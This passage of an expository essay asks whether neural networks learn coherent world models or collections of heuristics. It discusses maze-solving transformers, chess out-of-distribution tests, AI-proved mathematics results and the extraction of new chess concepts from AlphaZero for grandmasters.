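Mazes provide better evidence that a network uses its representation. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained networks of about 19 million parameters on mazes written as text. Each text listed the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then gave a start, a destination and the path between them. The two best networks solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

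The text separated the connections with semicolons. At each semicolon, some attention heads in the first layer combined the two squares just before it into a record of that connection. Spies and colleagues confirmed this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large set. One of the maze networks had a single feature for each connection. The other also had a general feature for semicolons, which may be why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes had failed.

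When the researchers switched a connection's feature on or off, the network often chose a path that fitted the altered maze. Switching features on worked better than switching them off. However, unlike Othello-GPT, the network did not have to infer a hidden state, because the text stated every connection.

None of these cases isolates the effect of openness. Poker, Karel and mazes all have fixed rules and a limited set of possible states, and the studies differ in their networks, training data and probes. A cleaner experiment would use one game and hide a little more of its state in each run, keeping everything else the same.

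### Do heuristics fail on new problems?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suggests that large collections of heuristics may also explain how networks play chess and solve mazes. If so, those networks should also fail in sufficiently new situations, just as she expects Othello-GPT's local rules to fail on a ten-by-ten board.

Othello-GPT would fail this test even if it had learned a perfectly general method, because its vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares and so it could not read or write the new moves. A fairer test would keep the squares and pieces the same and change how they are arranged.

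Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, did this for chess. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the move preferred by Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They first removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as one in which White has three queens. Then they tested the network on positions of kinds that it had never seen:

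| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| White has 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network almost always followed the rules, but its choice of moves was much less reliable. Some of the drop in the last column may come from the network choosing a different good move from Stockfish's, since an opening position has many. Complete games give a clearer comparison. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess and fifth when the starting positions were shuffled. It came last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, although about 96% of its moves were legal.

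Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network learned rules it can combine in new ways. They did not examine the network's internals, so their results can't rule out that it learned a bag of heuristics, a collection of local rules. Such a collection could also handle many new positions, because a strange position can be a new combination of familiar parts. For example, a rule about how a bishop moves along an open diagonal still works when there are three queens elsewhere on the board.

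We would expect local rules to fail more often where distant pieces matter. In a separate set of puzzles with unusual pieces, all the network's illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing its own king to attack. But the network made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

This network also had an easier task than Othello-GPT because its input was the current board, not a list of moves. It never had to work out the board state from the moves, a step at which the chess networks of Balogh and Jelasity may have made mistakes after unusual openings.

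The Manhattan experiment also shows that a network with an incoherent map can still perform well. The network trained on random routes implied an impossible street map but coped well with detours, because its training had prepared it for them. The network trained on shortest routes also implied an impossible map, and Quanta Magazine reports that its performance collapsed after a small disruption to the routes, which the magazine says a coherent map would have prevented. What counts as a new problem therefore depends on the training data as well as on the network's method.

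Results in mathematics also count against Mitchell's argument. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In October, for instance, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). Nobody had found a proof before, so the models could not have memorised one.

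Mitchell argues that language models rely on heuristics and that heuristics fail on sufficiently new problems. The proofs show that, for these systems in mathematics, at least one of those claims is wrong or needs to be narrowed, but they don't show which. A system might have learned general mathematical principles, or it might use a huge number of rough rules to suggest steps and then discard the steps that don't work. Chess programs have long played well by combining imperfect judgements with systematic search.

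The systems had also received further training after learning to predict text, so we can learn little from their success about what next-token prediction alone produces, which is the subject of the Othello experiments. It is also unclear whether the same systems would do as well on new problems in subjects where they cannot check their steps as reliably.

### Reading knowledge out of a network

How a network stores its knowledge matters most to people who want to learn from it. If the network has learned a compact law, researchers might be able to extract the law, check it and use it without the network, whereas a bag of heuristics may give them a long list of local rules.

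Games are a good place to try extracting knowledge from a network because researchers can test what they extract. AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes found many human chess concepts in the network, although it had never seen a human game.

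Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

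Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Keeping this sum small makes most of the entries zero, which gives a simpler concept. If the better line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

Many of these directions were useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

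1. **Can another network learn it?** They found positions that illustrated each concept and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if this helped the weaker version choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
2. **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

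Fewer than 2% of the original concepts remained. The first filter was not completely specific, because lessons built around one concept also improved the weaker version's play in randomly chosen positions. Some of the lessons may have improved its chess in general.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

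The study tested only four grandmasters, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage, so it is weak evidence about any single concept. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The lessons may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general.

The grandmasters received a set of examples rather than a stated principle, because the method doesn't produce a written description. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into moving a pawn in front of the king, then retreated to the same central square. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Schut and colleagues interpreted the concept behind this puzzle, but warned that their interpretation might not capture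 everything and acknowledged that the link between the concept's examples may not be obvious.

Even in chess, then, researchers can extract something useful without finding a short law. Human concepts may also explain less of a network's play in the layers that matter most. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another very strong chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Probes read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

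Findings are harder to check with text than with a game. Sparse autoencoders can find features in a language model without a list of labels, and Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found millions in Claude 3 Sonnet. But a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or for transport infrastructure corresponds to a concept people already have. A new law would have to relate several things, and researchers would need a way to test whether it was true.

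In the experiment on planetary orbits, a search for the network's law of gravity produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems. Researchers could tell that the formulas were wrong because they already knew Newton's law. In a subject without a known law, disagreement between samples would still be a warning, but researchers might mistake a single neat formula for a discovery.

A general law can still be inferred from a long list of local rules if the rules follow a pattern. Someone who had never heard of Othello could examine the neurons that detect legal moves and notice that they all respond to the same kind of line. A pattern might be harder to find in the rules for disc colours. Much of what people write about, such as how friendships end or why companies fail, may follow no short rule, and an accurate description of the network's knowledge could be almost as long as the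 network itself.

Answers on some subjects can be partly checked. A computer can check a proof, tests can reveal errors in a program, and an experiment can test a scientific prediction. But these methods check only the network's answer. To learn how the network reached it, researchers would still need to intervene on the network, as in the Othello and maze studies, and show that changing the supposed rule inside it changes its answers in the way the rule predicts.
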